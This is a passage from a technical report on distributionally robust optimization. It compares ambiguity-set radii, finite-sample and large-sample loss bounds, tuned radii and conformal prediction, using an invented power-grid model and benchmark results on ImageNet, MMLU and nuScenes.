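Unknown constants are now less of a problem for bounded quantities, because Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, reworked the earlier proofs to get explicit values. If each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and the distance between two cases is the largest difference in any one quantity, then no two distributions can be more than 1 apart. The average distance between the true distribution and the data is then at most $2.42/N^{1/2}$ in one dimension, $3.72/N^{1/3}$ in three and $1.82/N^{1/9}$ in nine.

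These figures bound the average distance over repeated samples, so a 95 percent radius needs a margin for unlucky samples. Replacing one data point moves $1/N$ of the probability by at most 1 unit, which changes the Wasserstein distance by at most $1/N$. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to quantities that no single data point can change by much, then gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)/(2N)}$. For 3,000 points and $\eta = 0.05$, this is 0.022 in any dimension. Adding it to the bound on the average gives a radius with no unknown constant.

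| Dimension | Bound on the average distance, 3,000 points | 95 percent radius | Data needed to halve the bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.067 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.280 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.421 | 0.444 | 32 times |
| 9 | 0.748 | 0.770 | 512 times |

In the invented grid example, the loss averaged 0.05 and rose by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the worst-case loss was at most 0.05 plus twice the radius. If nine quantities in these units describe an operating point, a radius of 0.77 raises that limit to 1.59, which gives the developer no information because the loss never exceeds 1. With 100 quantities, the bound on the average distance is 1.83, and the set contains every possible distribution.

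### The cost of dimension

In ten dimensions, halving the radius requires 1,024 times as much data. The grid operator would need about 3.1 million operating points instead of 3,000. Collecting them at one point an hour would take 350 years, and because consecutive hours are not independent, they would provide less information than 3.1 million independent points.

Better mathematics will not remove this problem. Kuhn and colleagues describe the curse of dimensionality as fundamental and the rate as essentially optimal. To see why, suppose the true distribution spreads evenly over all combinations of nine quantities. To turn it into the empirical distribution, each bit of probability has to move at least as far as the nearest data point. The cases within a distance $t$ of a given data point fill a cube of side $2t$, so 3,000 such cubes cover at most a share $3{,}000\times(2t)^9$ of the space,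 which is less than half until $t$ reaches about 0.19. Averaged over the whole space, the distance to the nearest data point is at least 0.18 for any sample.

The smallest radius that could work in this case is therefore 0.18, while the table supports a radius of 0.77. Perfect constants would lower the supported radius to 0.18, but that would still add about 0.37 to the grid model's average loss of 0.05.

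Real data are rarely spread so evenly. Fournier mentions work by Dudley, Weed and Bach, and others on distributions that occupy only a lower-dimensional part of the space, where the rate depends on the dimension of that part. Power-grid data may be like this, because demand, generation and the state of the network determine the line flows. Thousands of measurements might then depend on a few dozen underlying causes. But a few dozen dimensions is still far too many for these radii, and a developer who claimed a lower number would have to justify it.

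### Sets in one dimension

The radius becomes small if the developer gives up on describing whole operating points and looks only at the losses. These are single numbers between 0 and 1, so the problem has one dimension, and an inequality that Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 applies. Let $F(x)$ be the true probability of a loss of at most $x$, and let $F_N(x)$ be the fraction of the test points with a loss of at most $x$. With the best constant, which Massart found in 1990, the inequality states that with probability at least $1-\eta$

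$$\max_x|F_N(x)-F(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}} .$$

In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves. The losses span an interval of length 1, so the area cannot exceed the largest gap. The radius for the grid model is therefore

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times3{,}000}}\approx0.025 .$$

This formula holds for every distribution of losses between 0 and 1 and for any number of independent test points, and it contains no unknown constant. By comparison, reducing the radius to 0.025 for ten evenly spread quantities would take at least 4 trillion data points. The formula also improves on the 0.067 in the table. In one dimension, direct calculation shows that the average distance is at most $0.5/\sqrt N$, about a fifth of the general bound, which suggests how loose the general bounds can be.

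The worst distribution in the set raises every loss by 0.025, so at 95 percent confidence the true average loss of the grid model is at most 0.075. This limit on the average is useful, but a radius of this size is much less informative about rare failures.

The small radius is valid only for a model that the developer froze before collecting the test points. Retraining changes the losses, so the old set no longer applies. For the frozen model, the set still has part of the benefit of coverage, because it limits the average loss, the CVaR and any other summary of the losses at the same time.

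A developer who needs a bound for every model can sometimes build it from several one-dimensional sets. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, assume that the quantities describing a case are independent. They construct a separate Wasserstein set for each quantity and combine every distribution in one set with every distribution in the others. The confidence levels multiply, so ten sets at about 99.5 percent confidence give 95 percent overall. The one-dimensional formula gives a radius of 0.032 for each of the ten sets, and four times as much data halves each radius.

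The centre of the combined set contains every combination of the observed values, not just the combinations in the data. For ten quantities and 3,000 points, that is about $6\times10^{34}$ cases. Chaouach and colleagues define a second, convex set that is suited to duality for a wider range of loss functions.

They suggest that networks are a suitable application when inputs at different places hardly affect one another. A power grid is a poor fit because a cold evening raises demand in every district at once. Their first set contains only distributions with independent components, so it excludes a true distribution with dependent components no matter how large the radii are. It therefore leaves out the cases that a grid operator fears most, in which several loads peak together more often than they would if they were independent.

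### Data in categories

Suppose now that every case falls into one of $m$ categories, such as combinations of season, hour and weather, and that the loss depends only on the category. A distribution is then a list of $m$ probabilities, and a divergence set can contain the true one. Rahimian and Mehrotra give the usual rule. As the data accumulate, $N$ times the chi-square divergence between the true and the observed probabilities comes to follow the chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, a standard curve that statisticians have tabulated. The count is $m-1$ because the probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the last one. The radius is

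$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\eta}}{N},$$

where the numerator is the value that the chi-square distribution stays below with probability $1-\eta$. For 100 categories at 95 percent confidence the numerator is 123.2, and with 3,000 points the radius is about 0.041. A KL set needs half that, about 0.021. If the losses of the grid model have an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the chi-square set gives a worst-case average of $0.05+\sqrt{0.041}\times0.1$, or about 0.07, for this model. The set bounds the loss of every other model at the same time.

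This rule guarantees its stated confidence only in the limit of infinite data, where the chi-square distribution is exact. The error is worst for rare categories. If a category has a positive true probability but no observations, the true distribution is infinitely far from the centre, and no radius is large enough. A category with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of being absent from 3,000 points, which is already all the error the rule allows. A category with a probability of 1 in 3,000 is absent from a sample of that size 37 percent of the time, so the real confidence is at most 63 percent.

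Finer categories make this worse. Dividing three continuous quantities into ten levels each gives 1,000 categories. If all are equally likely, about 50 will be empty in a sample of 3,000, and the set will practically never contain the true distribution. The rule would still produce a radius of 0.36, so an operator who did not look at the counts would have no warning.

A Wasserstein set can include distributions that give probability to empty categories. For finite lists of cases, the literature offers radii that seem to need no unknown constants. Surveys by Rahimian and Mehrotra and by Chen and Paschalidis both reproduce one by Zhao and Guan, $r=B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\eta)/N}$, where $B$ is the largest distance between two cases. This formula cannot be right in general. If there are 100 equally likely categories, each one unit from every other, the Wasserstein distance is the share of the probability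 that has to change category. With 3,000 data points, the distance between the sample and the true distribution averages about 0.072. The formula gives a radius of 0.045, and a set of that size would miss the true distribution in about 99 percent of samples or more. A radius by Ji and Lejeune, also in both surveys, comes to 0.112, which is enough for 100 categories but too small for 1,000, where the average distance is about 0.22.

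Neither formula takes account of the number of categories. For categories one unit apart, a radius that does so is

$$r=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{m-1}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}} .$$

The first term limits the average distance, and the second is the same allowance for bad luck as before. The formula holds for any number of points, giving 0.113 for 100 categories and 0.31 for 1,000. The radius must depend on the number of categories because a fine enough grid of them can approximate any continuous distribution in a bounded region. If the radius shrank as $1/\sqrt N$ without depending on that number, it would contradict the $N^{-1/d}$ limit.

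## Can a smaller set still give a valid bound?

A coverage guarantee holds for every model and every loss function at once, which is why it needs such a large radius. A developer with one model and one loss function only needs the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set to be a valid performance bound for that model, even if the set misses the true distribution $P_0$. Operations researchers call it "out-of-sample disappointment" when the true loss exceeds the bound. Kuhn and colleagues treat this as one of the two main criteria for judging a decision based on data, along with how far the decision falls short of the best possible one.

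A set can meet this requirement without containing $P_0$, because it only has to extend far enough in the direction that increases the expected loss. For example, a chi-square set around 3,000 continuous measurements contains $P_0$ with probability zero, but its worst-case average can still exceed the true average in 95 percent of samples.

### The one-degree rule

For a frozen model and a chi-square set of radius $r$, the worst-case average loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt r\,s$, where $\bar\ell$ is the measured average loss and $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured losses. To reach the true average $\mu$, the set therefore needs a radius of $(\mu-\bar\ell)^2/s^2$. Multiplying this radius by $N$ gives the square of the measured average's error, with the error measured in standard errors. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this error approaches a standard normal as data accumulate,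 so the distribution of its square approaches a chi-square with one degree of freedom.

Art Owen developed this reasoning in the late 1980s for a logarithmic divergence, under the name "empirical likelihood". Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extended it to a broad family of smooth divergences and to problems in which the developer also optimizes over models. Their radius for an upper limit is

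$$r=\frac{\chi^2_{1,\,1-2\eta}}{N}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the numerator is the 90th percentile of the chi-square distribution, 2.706, because an upper limit fails only when it is too low. This numerator gives the radius for a chi-square set, and a KL set again needs half that radius.

In the invented grid example, the 3,000 losses average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The radius is 2.706/3,000, or about 0.0009, and the margin is $\sqrt{0.0009}\times0.1$, or 0.003, which gives the operator an upper limit of 0.053 on the average loss. The coverage rule for 100 categories gave a radius of 0.041 and a margin of 0.020, nearly seven times as large. Since 2.706 is the square of 1.645, the smaller margin equals 1.645 standard errors, so for a frozen model the upper limit from the ambiguity set is the same as the usual textbook confidence limit.

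The two margins differ because the set must get a different number of quantities right in each case. Duchi and colleagues also treat several averages at once. Ten losses require ten degrees of freedom if none of them is a combination of the others. The numerator then rises to 18.3 and the margin to 0.008, and the limit holds for all ten losses together. With 100 categories, any loss that depends only on the category is a combination of 99 basic losses and a constant. The coverage rule, with its 99 degrees of freedom, is therefore the same rule applied to every such loss at once.

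### Training on the same data

When the developer trains the model on the same data, the one-degree rule makes the minimized worst-case loss an upper limit on the lowest true loss that any model in the family can achieve. The trained model's own true loss may be higher than that lowest loss. In a small family of smooth models, the gap between these two true losses usually shrinks faster than the margin, so it matters little in large samples. The exact form of the result requires a single best model, but a neural network usually has many parameter settings that perform equally well.

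The 1,000 candidate models from the start of the report show how the bound can fail. Each has a true average loss of 0.05, but the lowest measured average is about 0.044. Adding the margin of 0.003 gives a bound of 0.047, which is below the true loss. With that many independent candidates, this would happen in practically every sample.

Henry Lam's *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) addresses this problem by calibrating the radius to the largest standardized error over the whole family of models, again for large samples. The resulting sets may have little or no chance of containing $P_0$, and their validity depends instead on how the averages behave. For the 1,000 independent candidates, the same principle gives a radius of about 0.005 and a margin of 0.007, so the limit becomes 0.051, just above the true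 value. A large network has far more than 1,000 effective candidates, and computing the right radius for it is much harder.

### Large samples and actual samples

Duchi and colleagues' results require only that the loss have finite variance, a much weaker condition than the light tails assumed for the Wasserstein coverage radius. Their theory also covers some dependent data, provided that conditions do not drift over time and the influence of the past fades quickly. Dependent data still need a larger margin. If 3,000 hourly records contained as much information about the average as 300 independent ones, an adequate margin would be about 0.0095 instead of 0.003.

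But the stated confidence is exact only in the limit of infinite data, and the real confidence can be much lower when failures are rare. Suppose the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and a model's true failure rate is 1 in 1,000. About 20 percent of tests with 3,000 points will contain one failure or none. With one failure, the one-degree rule gives an upper limit of 0.00088, and with none it gives zero. Both limits are below the true rate of 0.001, so the real confidence is about 80 percent, not 95. For a model that fails once in 3,000 cases, it drops to 63 percent.

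Finite-sample limits for a frozen model do exist. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, uses only the fact that losses lie between 0 and 1, and gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)/(2N)}$. Maurer and Pontil proved a sharper inequality in 2009 for losses with a small spread. Its margin is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\eta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\eta)}{3(N-1)} .$$

The first term is the margin of a chi-square set with a radius 2.7 times that of the one-degree rule. The second term covers the possibility that $s$ is too small because the sample missed rare, large losses. The table compares these margins for the grid model at 95 percent confidence.

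| Method | What it limits | Valid for | Margin above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square set, 1 degree | Average loss of one frozen model | Large samples | 0.003 |
| Chi-square set, 10 degrees | Ten average losses fixed in advance | Large samples | 0.008 |
| Chi-square set, 99 degrees | Every loss that depends only on the 100 categories | Large samples | 0.020 |
| Maurer and Pontil | Average loss of one frozen model | Any sample size | 0.008 |
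| Hoeffding | Average loss of one frozen model | Any sample size | 0.022 |
| One-dimensional Wasserstein set | Average, CVaR and other summaries for one frozen model | Any sample size | 0.025 |

For a safety claim, the relevant margin for a smaller set is therefore about 0.008, because 0.003 relies on an approximation that the developer cannot check from the data alone. Even then, the bound limits only the average loss and does little to limit rare failures. By Markov's inequality, an average loss of 0.053 still allows a failure probability of up to 5.9 percent.

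### Wasserstein sets without the curse of dimensionality

The Wasserstein radius needed for coverage shrinks as $N^{-1/d}$, but the error of a measured average shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension. Kuhn and colleagues report an analysis by Blanchet and Shapiro in which $1/\sqrt N$ is the critical rate for the radius. If the radius shrinks faster, the effect of robust training becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. At the critical rate, robust training acts as a regularizer whose effect is comparable to the sampling error.

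Blanchet, Kang and Murthy derived a radius of this order in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2019). Gao explains in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) that they look for the smallest set that, with high probability, contains a distribution (not necessarily $P_0$) under which the truly best parameters are optimal.

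For example, when estimating a mean under squared loss, the best estimate for any distribution is its mean. Shifting every data point by the sampling error is enough to make the true mean optimal, so the required distance is the size of that error. With 3,000 points and a standard deviation of 0.1, the error stays below 0.0036 in 95 percent of samples.

The result is a large-sample confidence region for the best parameters, and it does not necessarily bound the loss. In the same example, the true loss is the variance of the quantity, but the shifted data have the sample variance, which may be too small. If the quantity follows an exponential distribution and the developer measures distance by the square root of the average squared movement, the worst-case loss is below the true loss in about 8 percent of large samples. The set still contains a distribution with the right mean in 95 percent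 of large samples.

Gao proved a finite-sample bound on the loss itself. The core of the argument can be shown with a frozen model whose loss rises by at most $L$ per unit of distance, when no two cases are more than one unit apart. The losses then span at most $L$, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of their average to $L\sqrt{\ln(1/\eta)/(2N)}$. For 3,000 points, this is $L$ times a radius of 0.022, in any number of dimensions. The radius for coverage in nine dimensions was 0.77, about 35 times as large. With $L=2$, the average loss plus $L$ times the radius is 0.095 for the grid model, compared with 1.59 using the coverage radius.

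For a frozen model, this gains nothing over applying Hoeffding's inequality directly, since the grid model's losses span only 1. Gao's contribution concerns trained models. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, the theorem states that with high probability

$$\mathbb E_{P_0}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta,Z)]+\epsilon_N\quad\text{for every }\theta ,$$

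where the residual $\epsilon_N$ is of order $1/N$, again up to logarithmic factors. The developer can therefore train and bound the loss on the same data. The theorem needs three kinds of assumption:

- The loss must have limited steepness, or a gradient that changes at a limited rate.
- The true distribution must satisfy an inequality that controls how far averages can stray.
- The family of models must not be too rich, which Gao measures by how many models it takes to approximate the whole family, or by how well its losses can fit random noise.

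Gao applies the result to problems including linear prediction, portfolio choice, inventory ordering and some neural networks. Earlier finite-sample results at this rate covered narrower classes. For example, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues covered linear and kernel models.

A developer can't compute a radius from the rate alone, because the rate leaves out a constant. For 3,000 points, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.018, but a constant of 40 would make the radius 0.73, close to the radius needed for coverage. The residual also depends on a constant. $1/N$ is 0.0003, so a constant of 10 would make the residual about three times the operator's target of 0.001. A loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at the point of failure also violates the smoothness assumptions.

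The developer can replace this jump with a ramp that rises from 0 at a loss of 0.5 to 1 at a loss of 0.9. The ramp's average is an upper limit on the failure probability. Its average on the test data is zero, since no test loss exceeded 0.5. But the ramp rises by up to 5 per unit of distance, so a radius of 0.022 adds 0.11. The limit is therefore 11 percent, far above the target.

Two later papers removed the residual. In *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023) proved that, for bounded data and smooth losses, the worst-case loss alone is an upper bound with high probability, for finite samples and a radius of order $1/\sqrt N$. Le and Malick's *Universal Generalization Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2024) extended such guarantees to general ways of measuring distance and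 to networks with units such as the ReLU, which Gao's smoothness condition excludes. In both papers, "exact" means that no error term is left over, but the radius still contains constants that depend on the family of models and may be too big to be useful for a large network.

A more direct argument works for linear rules. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study models whose loss depends on the inputs only through a weighted sum. Each choice of weights turns a case into a single number, so the set only has to account for the distributions of these sums, not the joint distribution of all the inputs. Standard theory on sets bounded by a flat surface suggests an error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$ across all weights at once. With 100 inputs, halving this error takes four times as much data, whereas halving the coverage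 radius would take $2^{100}$ times as much.

The bounds of Wu and colleagues hold for finite samples and for Wasserstein distances of any order. They cover general measures of risk, including CVaR, as well as expected loss. This matters for safety because an average can hide a small number of severe errors. The bounds apply only to models that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, which excludes most modern networks unless the developer freezes all but the last layer and trains that layer on fresh data.

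### The smallest set at very high confidence

In *From Data to Decisions: Distributionally Robust Optimization Is Optimal* (2021), Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn looked for the least cautious bound whose probability of being wrong falls at least as fast as $e^{-rN}$ for a chosen rate $r$. In the basic case of independent data and finitely many possible outcomes, this bound is the worst-case loss over a KL set of radius $r$. As $N$ grows, the radius stays fixed and the confidence rises towards certainty, whereas the other rules fix the confidence and let the radius shrink.

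The set uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D(\hat P_N\,\|\,P)$, with the data as the first argument. Unlike the usual KL set, a reversed set of radius $r$ can move a share $1-e^{-r}$ of the probability to an outcome that is absent from the data, which is 0.1 percent at a radius of 0.001. If the list of outcomes includes a failure, the worst distribution now gives it a positive probability, whereas at the start of the report that probability was zero.

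For finitely many outcomes, the probability that this set fails to contain $P_0$ also falls at the rate $e^{-rN}$. So when the bound's failure probability must fall this fast, dropping the requirement that the set contain $P_0$ does not allow a smaller set, to first order. The one-degree rule makes the set much smaller only at moderate confidence levels such as 95 percent.

The optimality result concerns only rates, so it does not determine the confidence level at 3,000 points. Setting $e^{-rN}$ equal to 0.05 gives a radius of 0.001, but the true probability of a miss may exceed 0.05 by a factor that grows more slowly than an exponential in $N$. For $m$ categories, a standard counting argument shows that this factor is at most $(N+1)^m$. Using that bound to guarantee 95 percent coverage for 100 categories requires a radius of 0.27, about 270 times as large.

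### Sets shaped to the problem

A developer can also keep coverage and change the shape of the set. Schuurmans and Patrinos (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization using Cost-Aware Ambiguity Sets*, limit the distribution only in the direction that raises the loss of a promising model. They assume finitely many outcomes, with a known loss for each model in each outcome. Their method has four steps:

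1. Divide the data into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Train a candidate model on the training part in the ordinary way.
3. Use the calibration part to compute an upper limit $\alpha$ on the candidate's true average loss.
4. Take as the ambiguity set every distribution under which the candidate's average loss is at most $\alpha$, and choose the final model by its worst-case loss over this set.

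The set contains $P_0$ whenever $\alpha$ is a correct limit. The guarantee therefore holds for finite samples, and it covers the final model even though the choice of that model depends on the calibration data. The final model's worst-case loss is never above $\alpha$, because the candidate can still be chosen.

Schuurmans and Patrinos suggest a rule for dividing the data that leaves 662 of 3,000 points for calibration. With 662 points and category losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.048 at 95 percent confidence. The finite-sample Wasserstein radius for 100 categories one unit apart was 0.113, which could raise the average loss by up to 0.113. Schuurmans and Patrinos prefer a bound that replaces the lowest losses in the sample with the largest possible loss and is often tighter than Hoeffding's.

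They tested the method on an invented bicycle-sharing service that had to place three stations to serve 50 points of interest. Across 100 data sets, at 99 percent confidence, it gave lower upper bounds on cost than total-variation, KL and Wasserstein sets and found better locations. The conventional sets needed relatively large amounts of data to give informative bounds. The method also did better than only certifying the candidate on the calibration data, so the final optimization step improved the results.

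The set is large in every other direction, so a different model's worst-case loss can be as high as $\alpha$ plus the largest amount by which its loss exceeds the candidate's in any category. If $\alpha$ is 0.10 and the new model's loss is 0.4 higher in one rare category, the bound may rise to 0.50. The bound remains valid for the new model but may be of little use.

The structured sets of Chaouach and colleagues suit a power grid poorly because they assume independence, but they can also treat several quantities as one group. For bounded data, their finite-sample radius shrinks at a rate set by the size of the largest group instead of the total number of quantities. With twelve quantities in four independent groups of three, halving the radius takes about 8 times as much data, compared with 4,096 times for an ordinary Wasserstein set. If the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on one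 group, the search for the worst distribution also splits into a smaller problem for each group.

Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, divide the space of cases into regions and limit how far probability may move from each one. An ordinary Wasserstein set has a single limit for the whole space, so the worst-case distribution can concentrate all of its movement in the one region that affects the loss. The dual problem has a separate multiplier for each region and can still be solved for many common losses. A grid operator might set a separate limit for winter evenings, so that uncertainty about summer nights does not inflate it.

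Their experiment places two fire stations in a rectangular city, each responsible for part of the area. They drew 100 samples of 100 incidents and chose the limits by simulation so that each kind of set would contain the true distribution with 70 percent confidence. The ordinary set had a radius of 0.319, and the limits for the three regions were 0.100, 0.195 and 0.109. These add up to 0.404, so the new set allows more movement in total and is not a smaller version of the old one. The new set led to a lower true cost than the ordinary set in 93 of the 100 trials for one station and in 68 for the other.

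The advantage is in the quality of the decisions. Papagoudis and Boskos do not report how often the computed limits held in the experiment. Their simulation also used a known family of distributions that included the true one, and a real operator would not have such a family. They leave a finite-sample guarantee to future work, so a developer cannot yet use these sets to support a safety claim at a stated confidence.

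### What a smaller set gives up

The one-degree rule is valid for a loss that the developer fixed before seeing the data. If the grid operator later wants to limit the cost of false alarms, a coverage guarantee would already apply to that cost. With a smaller set, the operator has to choose the radius again, either on new data or with enough degrees of freedom to allow for every loss that might have been chosen. Papagoudis and Boskos retain coverage because engineers often make several decisions under the same uncertainty.

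A smaller radius also changes training less. At a radius of 0.0009, the test point with the highest loss (0.5) would receive 14 percent more weight than in an ordinary average. At the coverage radius of 0.041, it would receive 91 percent more. A developer who wants the model to improve on difficult cases may therefore need a larger radius for training than for the bound.

The smaller set leaves almost no room for distribution shift. A chi-square radius of 0.0009 excludes every distribution that omits three of the 3,000 test points. If winter evenings make up 10 percent of the test data and 11 percent of the cases in operation, that change alone produces a divergence of 0.0011, which exceeds the radius. The coverage radius would allow an increase to about 16 percent, but it is that large to account for sampling error, which may already take up the whole radius.

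## What is lost when the size is tuned on data?

Few developers take their radius from the formulas of the last two sections, because the constants are rarely known. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice they select the radius by validation or treat it as a setting to tune. Tuning often produces a better model, but the stated confidence of a bound comes from the derivation of its radius, so that confidence does not apply when the radius is tuned instead.

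### Cross-validation

Cross-validation selects the radius that gives the best performance on data not used for training. A typical version has four steps:

1. Write down a grid of candidate radii, such as 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.
2. Divide the data into five equal parts.
3. For each radius, train on four parts and measure the average loss on the fifth. Repeat until every part has served once as the test, and average the five results.
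4. Take the radius with the lowest average and retrain on all the data.

At any radius, the worst-case loss is still, by definition, an upper limit on the model's expected loss under every distribution in the set. But the four steps do not show that the true distribution $P_0$ is in the set, or that the worst-case loss exceeds the true loss. The procedure favors radii that give a low loss and does not check whether the computed limit was high enough. If it selects radius zero, the "worst-case" loss is the average loss over the training data. Even for a frozen model, that average is below the true expected loss in about half of all samples.

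### Resampling

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also describe a procedure that does check the limit. It uses the bootstrap, a statistical technique that imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the old one:

1. Draw 3,000 points at random from the 3,000 available, putting each one back after drawing it. About 1,900 different points appear in the draw, and about 1,100 do not.
2. For each candidate radius, train on the drawn points and compute the worst-case loss.
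3. Record whether this figure is at least as high as the average loss on the points left out.
4. Repeat many times, and choose the smallest radius that passes in 95 percent of the repetitions.
5. Retrain on all the data with that radius.

This procedure is designed to give a performance bound, not coverage of $P_0$. The 95 percent confidence is an estimate, with no proof that it holds for the actual number of data points, because the resamples can contain only what was in the original sample. If the original sample contains no failures, neither does any resample, so radius zero passes every repetition and the computed limit on the failure probability is zero. For a model that fails once in 3,000 cases, the real confidence is therefore at most 63 percent, as with the one-degree rule.

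### Searching many radii on the same data

Suppose the operator of the invented power grid trains 20 models, each with a different radius. The operator then uses the same 3,000 test points, none of them used in training, to compute a 95 percent upper limit on each model's average loss, and reports the model with the lowest limit. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being too low. If the 20 errors are independent, the chance that at least one limit is too low is up to 64 percent, and choosing the lowest limit makes it more likely that the operator reports one of these. When all the models have the same true loss, the reported limit is too low whenever any of the 20 is. Models trained at neighbouring radii are similar, so the real chance would be lower than 64 percent, but the operator cannot tell how much lower.

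The first of two remedies is to fix the list of 20 radii in advance and divide the 5 percent among them, so that each limit has at most a 0.25 percent chance of failing. With Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the margin above the measured average from 0.022 to 0.032. The statement then holds for all 20 models at once, so the operator may choose any of them. It no longer holds if the operator adds a twenty-first after seeing the results.

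The other remedy is to set aside a separate calibration sample, here 1,000 of the 3,000 points. The operator searches freely on the other 2,000, freezes one model, and computes the limit once on the 1,000, with a margin of 0.039. In this example, the first remedy gives a tighter limit if there are fewer than 400 candidates. But the separate sample allows any search, even if nobody recorded how many candidates it tried. If the operator retrains after a disappointing limit, new data is again required.

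With either remedy, the guarantee covers the mean loss of the chosen model under $P_0$, and the radius is only a training setting.

### Two ways to correct a quantile

A developer can also use a calibration sample to bound how often a model does badly, instead of its average loss. The usual method is conformal prediction. In the standard version, split conformal prediction, the developer freezes the model and gives each of $N$ calibration cases a score that is higher for a worse prediction. The developer then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at rank $(1-\delta)(N+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. If the calibration cases and a new case are independent draws from the same distribution, whatever its shape, the new score is at or below the threshold with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the grid model's 3,000 losses and $\delta=0.05$, the threshold is the 150th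 highest loss.

This probability is an average over all the calibration samples that the developer might have drawn. Some samples give a threshold that is too low, and others make up for it. A safety claim needs the stronger statement

$$\Pr\big[\,P_0(\text{score}\le\hat q)\ge 1-\delta\,\big]\ge 1-\eta ,$$

where $\hat q$ is the threshold and the outer probability is over calibration samples. Long and colleagues compare two ways of achieving it. Both start from the empirical quantile, the score below which a fraction $1-\delta$ of the calibration scores lie.

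Conformal prediction raises the level of the quantile. Instead of the level $1-\delta$, the developer uses

$$1-\delta+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2N}} ,$$

which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. In the grid example, at 95 percent confidence, the threshold moves from the 150th highest loss to the 82nd. This is more than necessary. A threshold is high enough if it is at least the true quantile, and whether a given rank achieves that depends only on how many calibration scores fall below the true quantile. That number follows a binomial distribution, so the developer can calculate the smallest sufficient rank exactly. It is about the 131st highest loss.

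DRO leaves the level alone and adds a margin to the value. Long and colleagues use a strict form of the Wasserstein distance, which limits the farthest that any probability moves instead of the average movement. If no probability moves farther than $r$ along a line, no quantile shifts by more than $r$. The empirical quantile plus $r$ is therefore a valid threshold for every distribution in the set. To contain $P_0$ with confidence $1-\eta$, they use the radius

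$$r=\frac1m\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}} ,$$

where $m$ is a lower bound on the density of the scores, meaning the probability per unit of score, everywhere between their lowest and highest possible values. The density enters because a small error in level becomes a large error in value where scores are sparse. For 1,000 scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density is 1 and the radius at 90 percent confidence is 0.039. If the density falls to 0.1 anywhere in the range, the radius is 0.39. If it falls to zero, or if the scores have no upper limit, the formula gives no finite radius.

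Long and colleagues point out that $m$ is usually unknown, so in practice developers tune $r$ and lose the guarantee for $P_0$. The conformal correction does not require $m$. Its effect on the threshold depends mainly on the density near the target quantile, whereas the DRO radius depends on the lowest density anywhere. In large samples, the certified DRO margin is therefore always larger than even the Hoeffding margin, but the DRO margin covers every distribution in the set, not only $P_0$.

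A tuned radius can look better than it is. In one simulation with 1,000 exponentially distributed scores and a true threshold of 2.303, the Hoeffding version of conformal prediction gave an average threshold of 2.800 and DRO gave 2.483. But Long and colleagues chose a DRO radius that reached 95 percent confidence in repeated draws from the known distribution, which a developer with one sample cannot do. The exact binomial correction, which has a proven guarantee, would average about 2.47 by direct calculation.

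### Results on images, questions and vehicles

Long and colleagues tested the methods on three tasks, using 1,000 calibration cases for each. They aimed for 90 percent of new cases to fall below the threshold, with 90 percent confidence, and repeated each test with 1,000 random divisions of the data.

- On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, a ResNet-152 classifier gave each label a probability. The score was 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The threshold turns each prediction into a set of plausible labels, and a smaller set is more useful.
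- On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave each option a probability, and the score was defined in the same way.
- On nuScenes, a collection of driving data, a simple rule predicted where each of 49,787 road users would be after six seconds, assuming constant speed and direction. The score was the error in metres, and the threshold is the radius of a circle around the predicted position.

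In the table, "met" is the percentage of calibration samples for which at least 90 percent of the remaining cases fell below the threshold. "Met" should be at least 90. The sizes are averages over all samples.

| Method | ImageNet, met | Labels in set | MMLU, met | Options in set | nuScenes, met | Circle radius (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 54.7 | 1.8 | 55.7 | 1.76 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
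| Conformal, Hoeffding | 100.0 | 2.7 | 100.0 | 2.04 | 100.0 | 26.8 |
| Conformal, exact binomial | 90.4 | 2.0 | 89.1 | 1.84 | 89.0 | 24.8 |
| Conformal, Bernstein | 99.6 | 2.4 | 99.7 | 1.97 | 99.7 | 26.2 |
| DRO, smaller radius | 90.6 | 2.3 | 88.7 | 1.97 | 92.9 | 24.9 |
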